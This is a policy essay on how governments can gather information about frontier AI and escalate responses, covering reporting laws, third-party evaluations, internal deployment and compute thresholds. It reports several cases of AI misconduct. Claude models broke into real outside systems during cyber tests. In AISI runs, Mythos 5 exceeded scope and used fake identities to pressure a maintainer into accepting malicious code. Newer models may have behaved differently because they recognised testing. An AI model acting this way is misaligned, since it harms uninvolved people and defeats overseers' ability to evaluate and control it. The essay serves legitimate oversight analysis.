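# Graduated government responses to AI risk, and the information they depend on

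## What a graduated response is and why it depends on information

A graduated response to AI risk is a planned series of government measures that runs from mild to severe, such as requesting information, ordering an audit, and withdrawing a model from the market. The government chooses a measure according to its evidence of risk. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) was an early argument for gathering that evidence. Whittlestone and Clark claimed that a government which measured AI systematically could regulate faster, and could intervene earlier and "with a lighter touch than regulation". Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark was at Anthropic, a company that builds AI models, so the proposal came partly from the industry that governments would monitor.

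Such a government would gain visibility, meaning reliable and timely knowledge of what AI models can do, how well their safeguards work, how people use them and what effects follow.

### The case for measuring AI

In 2021 governments learned about AI mostly by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too slow and haphazard. Facial recognition and deepfakes (realistic fake videos) had surprised officials, although researchers had been working on the underlying techniques for well over a decade and anyone tracking the published results could have anticipated them. Governments already use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted something similar for AI. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about a question, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to detect changes.

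Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor AI systems already in use, and their worked example was bias in facial recognition. In 2018 an academic audit named Gender Shades found that commercial systems from several companies performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark proposed making such audits continuous instead of occasional.

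Whittlestone and Clark also wanted governments to track new capabilities before they reached the market. Officials could count papers by field, follow scores on standard tests, and estimate the computing power, data and money going into research. Some of the most useful signals would come from comparing two measures. If image recognition scores rose on an ordinary test but lagged on a harder version full of misleading pictures, they reasoned, then capability was improving faster than reliability. Likewise, if AI quickly got better at attacking software but not at defending it, that would be a reason to fund defence.

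The data would have six uses:

- checking whether deployed systems comply with the law, and checking again as developers update them
- ranking products publicly, much as the Energy Star label does for appliances
- giving impact assessments a common standard, so that industry does not mark its own work
- comparing one country's AI sector with another's
- steering research money towards neglected problems
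- warning early of risks and opportunities, for instance by noting who is using very large amounts of computing power

The "lighter touch" comes mainly from the rankings, shared standards and funding, which can change what companies do without prohibiting anything. IBM, for example, updated its systems after Gender Shades without a regulator ordering it to. But this is one company fixing a fixable flaw after some bad publicity, which is weak evidence that publicity would persuade a developer to hold back a profitable model.

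Whittlestone and Clark predicted three consequences if governments did nothing. First, companies would exploit the inaction and release technology that harmed third parties, while governments lacked the tools to respond. Second, officials would fall further behind the industry, be surprised by what it released, and legislate hastily and badly. Third, others would do the measuring, most likely industry-funded bodies that served commercial interests. The second prediction matters most for graduated response because it describes how a government can swing from doing nothing to acting clumsily and severely.

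They also saw that their proposal could fail if a government funded a "measurement body" with no connection to the officials who make decisions, because it would then produce information nobody had a use for. To avoid this, they proposed starting with small pilot projects, each answering a question that a particular policymaker had already asked.

Whittlestone and Clark's proposal has a limit that looks more serious now than it did then. They imagined officials seeing roughly what an ordinary customer could see, with no privileged access to companies' internal information. A government would therefore learn nothing directly about a model in internal deployment, which a developer uses inside the company before releasing it or without ever releasing it.

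### The dilemma of control

The deeper reason for wanting information early is a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, society can change it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Companies have invested by then and customers depend on the product, so both will resist change.

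Measurement eases the first half of this dilemma by providing some of the knowledge while change is still easy. It cannot provide all of it that early, since some effects appear only once millions of people are using a technology.

Collingridge put at least as much weight on a different remedy. As Genus and Stirling read him, he wanted decisions whose mistakes could be found quickly and undone easily. He preferred to take small steps and keep options open, and he distrusted experts with a stake in the technology they were judging. A graduated response can draw on both remedies. The government can use early information to decide when to act, and a mild first step limits the damage if that information is wrong. Asking the developer of a harmless model for information wastes some staff time, but banning the model could destroy a business.

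*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but often manageable. Regulators did well where a new technology did harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a new factory process that emits pollutants chemists already understand. They also did well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where accidents are rare and hard to predict, but technically competent organisations run the systems and engineers build in several layers of protection.

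The hard cases in *Social Control of Technological Risks* include newly discovered mechanisms of harm and "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose AI models fit that last description well. But there are only a few frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), which gives regulators a little of the advantage they have with nuclear plants. The article is optimistic about regulation, which usually lags behind a technology and then catches up, but it counts this pattern as success only where the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

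### Persuasion first, sanctions in reserve

A government that learns of a risk early must still decide how to respond. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) sets out the best-known theory of how a regulator should escalate. Ayres and Braithwaite developed it to settle a long dispute between those who thought companies obey the law only under threat of tough penalties and those who trusted persuasion. The book proposes an enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and, if that fails, sends a warning letter. The next steps are a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or suspended licence, and finally the permanent loss of the licence. The pyramid is widest at the base because most cases should end with persuasion, and the regulator eases off when the company starts to cooperate.

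Part of the reasoning comes from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma in which the company can comply or evade and the regulator can cooperate or punish. Each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate. If the two meet repeatedly, a good strategy is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the other side cheats, retaliating at once, and forgiving as soon as it cooperates again.

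Ayres and Braithwaite also reached the same policy from Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. The managers he met cared about money, and often also about doing right by patients or workers. Calculating managers will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades. But a regulator that mostly punishes insults conscientious managers, who then resist, and its inspectors spend their time in court.

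A penalty at the top of the pyramid can affect what happens at the bottom, even if almost nobody suffers it, because it changes whether a company gains by stalling. If nothing gets worse with time, a company that stalls puts off the cost of complying and may bargain the requirement down. If each refusal leads to a harsher step, settling early over a friendly conversation becomes the better option. The threat works best unspoken, because a manager who already means to comply can go on thinking of that as the decent thing to do, while one tempted to cheat still knows about the harsher penalties.

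The middle of the pyramid matters as much as its peak. Ayres and Braithwaite describe an agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. Using that power is politically impossible in all but the most extreme cases, and the station knows it, so the threat has little force. A very strict law can therefore end up being enforced very weakly. A government whose only power over a frontier developer was to ban its model would probably have the same problem.

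The evidence in the book is suggestive at best. A study of ninety-six Australian regulators had found a cluster of "benign big guns", agencies with enormous powers that they hardly ever used. The study had no adequate measure of whether those agencies achieved their goals, a question later researchers took up.

In this theory, mild enforcement helps to produce information. Friendly inspectors got tips from staff and directions to the incriminating files, while those who arrived as tough enforcers learned little. Staff also had a reason to talk because the same inspectors could punish. But a regulator can only begin to climb the pyramid once it knows that something is wrong, and Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, objected that theories of this kind offer little help with finding out. They pointed to sea fishing in England, where quotas relied heavily on boats reporting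 their own catches. Under-reporting was extensive, and government auditors judged the number of undetected breaches "impossible to determine". Baldwin and Black also noted that where a risk is potentially catastrophic, a regulator may have to start near the top of the pyramid rather than climb it step by step.

The classic pyramid responds to how a company behaves, but an AI developer can follow every rule and still produce a model that turns out to be dangerous. Persuasion relies on the developer's goodwill, which does not protect against a capability that nobody has noticed. A graduated response to AI therefore has to react to findings about the model as well as to the developer's conduct.

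### Tiered coverage and single regimes

Tiered coverage places heavier standing duties on larger developers or more capable models, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A law might require outside testing of every model whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A graduated response, by contrast, changes with the evidence. If the testers found that one of those models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, the government might order its developer to restrict access, then lift the order once better safeguards had been shown to work. One law can contain both, and the tiered duties may well produce the findings that prompt the response.

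A single regime applies the same duties to all covered developers regardless of new evidence. A strict regime might require a government licence before any covered model goes on sale, while a permissive one might require developers only to publish a safety policy. Both approaches have defenders, partly because companies know in advance what the law requires of them.

Ayres and Braithwaite thought that arguments over business regulation had been stuck for years on a similar choice, between strong state control and deregulation. To get past it, they proposed a second pyramid, for whole industries. The state first lets an industry regulate itself. If that fails, the state requires companies to write their own rules, which it approves and can enforce. The next level is ordinary government regulation with discretion over punishment, and the top level is regulation with automatic punishment.

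### Visibility as a building block

By 2023 the argument had moved on to how a law for the most capable models should look. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a group of two dozen contributors that included Whittlestone as well as staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed three building blocks:

- a process for setting and updating safety standards
- ways of giving regulators visibility into how companies develop frontier models
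- mechanisms to make sure that developers comply with the standards

Their reasons were that dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and that models spread. In February 2023 Meta gave access to its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied. Within a week users had posted the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on several websites in breach of the terms. By then LLaMA had reached the stage at which Collingridge expected control to become costly and slow, and controlling a model already copied across the internet may be impossible.

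Anderljung and colleagues listed four routes to visibility: voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting, audits, and legal protection for whistleblowers. The compliance block depends on these, because an authority cannot fine a developer or deny it market access for something the authority does not know about. The order in which Anderljung and colleagues would introduce measures is a kind of graduated response for the whole industry. They thought governments could start on standards and visibility immediately. They would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate.

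They outlined a similar approach for individual models. The assessed risk would determine whether a model could be released without special restrictions, released with safeguards such as identity checks on users, or not released at all. If an assessment was inconclusive, the developer would monitor the model closely for perhaps twelve months. If there was still no clear evidence of severe risk, the model could then move to the lowest category. These rules were for developers, backed by government measures, but they tied restrictions to the evidence and allowed them to be tightened or loosened.

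They asked for visibility well beyond what a customer has. Companies use models internally and test them on a small scale before wide release, and thieves can steal a model that was never for sale, so a regulator who waits for the release may be too late. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, arguing that a developer could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Published papers and public tests may have been a fair guide to facial recognition, but they are a poor guide to a model that only its developer has seen.

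Deeper access makes a government a target for spies and thieves, because it then holds sensitive details about frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues therefore advised regulators to collect only what they clearly need and to show it to few people. They also worried about staffing, since a regulator that understands less than the companies it oversees may end up serving them.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues found that most of the limited visibility came from outside government. This was close to what Whittlestone and Clark had predicted, although Anderljung and colleagues valued the private work and saw it as a supplement to official monitoring. Two public bodies now do some of this work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the American government, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does the same for the British government. Their task is harder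 than NIST's was with facial recognition, where testers knew exactly what counted as failure. *The Closing Window* concedes that work on how advanced AI might cause harm is still immature, and that the available tests often miss capabilities that matter.

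## Finding out what AI models can do

Governments can learn about an AI model from documents its developer publishes or files, incident reports, employees who speak up, government tests, evaluators working inside the company, and records of how people use the model. Nearly all of this information starts with the developer, so each source depends partly on what the developer looks for and agrees to share.

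### Safety frameworks and risk reports

The easiest source to obtain is what developers write about their own models. In a safety framework, a company explains which capabilities it would treat as dangerous and what it would do if a model had them. In a transparency report or risk report, it describes particular models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest developers to have a safety framework and to publish a transparency report before they release a new frontier model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter one (Goodwin, 2025). According to Brookings, a research institute, the transparency report must cover the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments.

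Officials who rely on developers' reports learn about a model around the same time as its customers do. They pay almost nothing for the information, but the developer chooses the tests and decides how to describe the results.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has checked several of these documents against non-public material. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. The evidence included a small staff survey with coarse questions, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and other later evidence supported it, but officials who had read only the report would not have had that evidence.

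The public version of the next risk report, in August, said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

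The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* notes that SB 53 forbids developers from lying about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. This ban probably would not cover a summary that is accurate but more reassuring than the evidence behind it.

### Reporting laws in California and New York

New York followed California with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Lawmakers replaced much of the original text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

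| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also has annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Large developers publish | Safety framework and transparency reports | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
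| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| New whistleblower protections | Yes | No |

Coverage is tiered, since a company's size and computing power determine its duties. The incident reports are what could prompt a government to act. In California, a report gives the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

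The laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Kris Yotam's wiki's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists four kinds in the New York law:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk that actually materialises
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test, in a way that increases catastrophic risk

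Both states define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

Some of the most revealing events of 2026 probably fall outside that list. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems belonging to other organisations. The models were taking cybersecurity tests, and their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A regulator would surely want to know about such incidents, but Anthropic probably had no duty to report them under these definitions, because they involved unauthorised access without any death, injury or billion-dollar loss.

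The deadlines also depend on the developer noticing the incident. Anthropic found three of the four cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed a batch of transcripts that contained the fourth case, which dated from January. The company found that batch in August while gathering material for METR. A 24-hour deadline would not have brought the incident to a government any sooner, because nobody at the company knew about it for seven months.

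New York's 72-hour deadline looks much stricter than California's, but the 72 hours start only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that spends three weeks deciding whether an event qualifies could still report on time.

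The maximum fines are small for companies of this size. SB 53 allows a fine when a large developer breaks its own published framework, which gives developers a reason to promise little. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin made roughly this complaint about Anthropic in an exchange reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Calvin said the company had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with nothing binding in it about internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. The same list of complaints mentions $500 billion of computing deals. A $1 million fine is negligible next to that, so bad publicity is likely to matter more.

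There is little public evidence yet of how either law works in practice. California's Office of Emergency Services is due to publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports in 2027, and New York's new office will begin issuing annual reports in 2028.

### Employees who speak up

An employee can tell officials what a company left out of its reports, even before a model is released. SB 53 protects staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer on another team who finds the same problem has weaker protection. New York's legislators dropped whistleblower protections and a requirement for outside audits from the final version of their bill, according to MultiState.

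Tips cost the government almost nothing, but an employee who gives one can lose their career. Tips are also hard to rely on, because officials can't schedule them and the employee may know only part of what happened or have a grudge. Officials therefore need another way to check what they are told. The nursing home inspectors Ayres and Braithwaite describe got tips because they visited regularly and staff knew them. Neither state law provides for routine visits to AI companies, so a worried employee has to contact a stranger.

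### Tests by government bodies

Governments can test models themselves. CAISI and AISI both test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and the American review of models before release is also voluntary. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a government can test the model without permission. CAISI tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's models this way in September 2025, running them on its own servers. When given a common jailbreak (a prompt written to bypass a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

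What testers find in closed models depends heavily on what the developer gives them. In September 2025, OpenAI described testing by CAISI and AISI that ordinary customers could not have done. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen vulnerability reports. For this work, it had access to prototype safeguards and to versions of the models with some protections removed.

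Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, which was its usual practice then but no longer is. The cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models were off. AISI was not looking for out-of-scope behaviour, but in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In one case it created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

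The test therefore showed how the model behaved as well as how good it was at hacking. It was also risky in itself, because it affected people who had not agreed to take part. It is less clear what the result implies for later models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they noticed they were being tested.

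AISI, a research body inside a British government department, can publish a report on such findings, warn ministers and advise the developer, but it has no power to order a fix or delay a release. This hardly mattered in the ChatGPT Agent case, because OpenAI wanted the flaws fixed as much as the testers did, but it would matter a great deal if fixing a problem meant withholding a profitable model.

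Evaluators may be unable to determine what a model can do even when its developer cooperates. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities and said it would need to build more hard tasks to do so. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend.

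METR (2026) depended more on Anthropic when it assessed the successor model, Mythos 5.1. It drew mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests during ten business days of access, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. A government body that tests a model in the last two weeks before release will likewise have to either write hard tests well in advance or rely mostly on what the developer reports.

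### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, much like the access an employee has. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. METR's two reviews that autumn give some idea of how far inspection can reach.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came before the new terms and drew only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm; they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report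 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither. But the internal report contained examples missing from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Private access did not change METR's overall verdict, though. That verdict will not last long, because a safety judgement based mainly on limited capability has to be repeated each time capability rises.

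METR had much more access for the November assessment. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer to let them.

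Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI helping with the research, but called that figure substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

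Readers cannot check most of this. The agreement let Anthropic redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this material because it could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to state its main conclusions and to say where redactions mattered, which is a useful protection because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

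The company had other ways to limit what METR learned. It could decline individual requests, and partway through it dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

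Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR shares a building with some AI company staff and has social ties to them, it has too few people, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. The objection about authority seems the strongest, and it also undermines the comparison with banks, because a bank cannot send its supervisor away or redact the supervisor's findings.

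Still, METR produced the most detailed outside account of a frontier developer's internal research so far. The study took about 27 person-weeks and covered one question at one company. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment. Governments could afford many such studies, but they would probably find it harder to recruit enough people who understand the work and are not about to join the company they are inspecting.

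### Monitoring models in use

Some facts about a model emerge only when people use it. Developers can search their records for misuse, and Amodei says Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Tests before release could not have shown that someone would try this. Companies run this monitoring themselves, so a government usually learns the results when a company publishes a report or chooses to contact it. Under SB 53, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state.

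Monitoring at this scale has to be automated. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from testing and training. A simple filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring, although Anthropic designed the search and its own model did the reviewing.

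To run such searches itself, a government would need access to enormous numbers of private conversations, which few citizens would accept. Less intrusively, it could ask the developer for counts and examples, then test whether the developer's monitoring works. METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks doing this at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. Neither approach works for models with public weights, because people can run them on their own computers, where the developer keeps no records.

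### The gap over internal deployment

Most of these sources cover models that are on sale or about to be, but the most capable model may be neither. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unreleased system called Model 2, which the company judged slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anyone following product launches would have thought Mythos 5 was the company's most capable model.

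An internal model may already be helping to build its successor. SB 53 partly covers internal models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they propose, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes two reporting channels in New York as well.

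Three months is a long interval at the current pace. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in three months as it used to make in six. The state receives a summary of the company's own assessment, and the August report showed how much a summary can leave out. The duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that does less assessment has less to send.

Outsiders have had deeper access to AI companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside their companies. Their agreement suggests that this kind of access is practical, but they were volunteers, and a developer with something to hide could have declined.

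### Confidentiality, sharing and registries

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information secret. If a company explained why its research had sped up, rivals could learn how to speed up theirs, which would make the problem worse. A detailed account of how a model got past its safeguards could help criminals. California takes these concerns into account by exempting incident reports from its public records law and requiring officials who handle them to consider trade secrets and public safety (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

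These are good arguments against publication, but weaker ones against telling a government in confidence, and Anthropic's answer to the British Parliament did not clearly distinguish the two. On 27 November 2026 the chair of the House of Commons business committee wrote to ask about the redactions in METR's November report. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the full report or the missing information (White 2026). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic keeps under review. Some caution was reasonable, because a parliamentary committee publishes much of what it receives. But White did not offer in the letter to let the committee read the report privately, or to let AISI do so, which already works with Anthropic on the security of its models.

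Officials who receive confidential information need to be able to pass it on. California may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other appropriate state agencies. It does not have to, so CAISI could miss a warning that a state office had on file. The EU collects its own reports under the AI Act. Some information also passes through METR, which lists AISI, the EU's AI Office and a Californian cybersecurity task force among its partners. METR is an odd channel between governments because it is a nonprofit whose access depends on the companies' goodwill.

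Another proposal, made in 2023 by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and two colleagues, is for developers of large models to register them with the national government and disclose basic facts about them in confidence. New York has adopted a more limited version that registers developers but not their models. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement with its identity, contact details and ownership, and pay a share of the cost of oversight, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

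The register would be considerably more useful if it also recorded the day each frontier model became available to most of its developer's employees. METR's November assessment relied on this date for Anthropic's models, which put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Developers could report it without revealing how they built their models. Officials would then know that a new model was in use inside a company and could ask about it while there was still time to act.

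## Choosing the signals that trigger a response

A government with good information still has to decide which findings should make it act. If it names these triggers in advance, developers can plan for them and officials will find them harder to ignore. Five kinds of signal could serve as triggers: training compute, capability evaluations, estimated risk, incidents, and the rate of progress. Each produces some misses (dangerous models it fails to flag) and some false alarms (safe models it flags).

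| Signal | Measurement | Earliest warning | Typical miss | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Count of arithmetic operations | Before training starts | A very efficient model | A large but harmless model |
| Capability evaluation | Test of one dangerous skill | During or soon after training | A model that underperforms | A skill that is no use outside the test |
| Estimated risk | Judgement combining capability, safeguards and exposure | Once test results exist | A route to harm that nobody considered | Several cautious assumptions multiplied together |
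| Incidents | Reports of real events | After something has gone wrong | An event outside the legal definition | A minor fault that looks like a pattern |
| Rate of progress | Change in scores or training measures over time | Before a dangerous model exists | Gains that the chosen measure leaves out | A quirk of measurement |

### Training compute as a first filter

A compute threshold applies once a model's training has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Before training starts, developers know roughly how many operations it will take. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

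The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The California and New York laws start at 10²⁶, ten times higher, so a model can be over the European threshold but under the American ones. All three laws use compute as a first filter. It narrows down the models that officials need to look at, but it is poor evidence that any one of them is dangerous.

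A training-compute threshold is a useful filter only while capability keeps pace with training compute. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Nicholas Caputo (2025) warned that governments were relying on developers to keep improving models by scaling up pretraining, which they might not continue to do. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers were already turning to other methods. One is reinforcement learning, usually the second stage, in which a model practises tasks such as coding and the developer's software rewards success. Many models also reason at length before they answer. This uses computing power after training, so it is not included in a training threshold.

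California's law counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but an operation used for reinforcement learning may add far more capability than one used for pretraining. The research group Epoch AI points out in its work on measuring capabilities that better software also lets developers reach the same capability with less compute.

Some leading models may already fall below the American threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. These include models that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese technology report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure also covers reinforcement learning, according to a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply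 points out that "most" allows for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well exceed the threshold.

California requires transparency reports only for frontier models, which excludes any model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic may therefore have had no duty to report on some models that advanced the frontier, and a more secretive company could lawfully have published nothing about such models. backslashN also worries about international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

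Lowering the threshold would reduce the misses but add false alarms. In October 2026 a bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). As computing gets cheaper, more start-ups will be able to afford that much, whether or not they build anything dangerous. So 10²⁶ looks too high to cover some Claude models, 10²⁵ may soon be low enough to cover ordinary companies, and no number in between would fix both problems.

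Publishing a threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) says that bank regulators had this problem with fixed thresholds, and argues that developers would find it harder to plan around thresholds that move. There is no sign that Anthropic was aiming just below the threshold, since many of the Claude models were far below it.

### Covering companies instead of models

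*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by policy analyst Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues that a law should apply to the few companies that do the most frontier AI development, regardless of the size of any particular model. The threshold might be based on a company's annual spending on AI research and development, possibly $1 billion.

They argue, in part, that training compute is a crude measure that quickly becomes outdated. They also argue that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it guards its models against theft and uses them internally. A law that starts with each finished model can easily overlook these practices because they are not properties of a single model. A high spending threshold would also exempt start-ups and universities.

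The argument for a spending threshold is persuasive for standing duties. Spending is easier to audit than capability, and a company can't fall below a $1 billion threshold by changing its training method. A firm might divide its spending among subsidiaries, so the law would have to count them together. The test would also miss a small group that copied or stole a strong model, and it could cover a large firm that spends that much on systems for recommending films.

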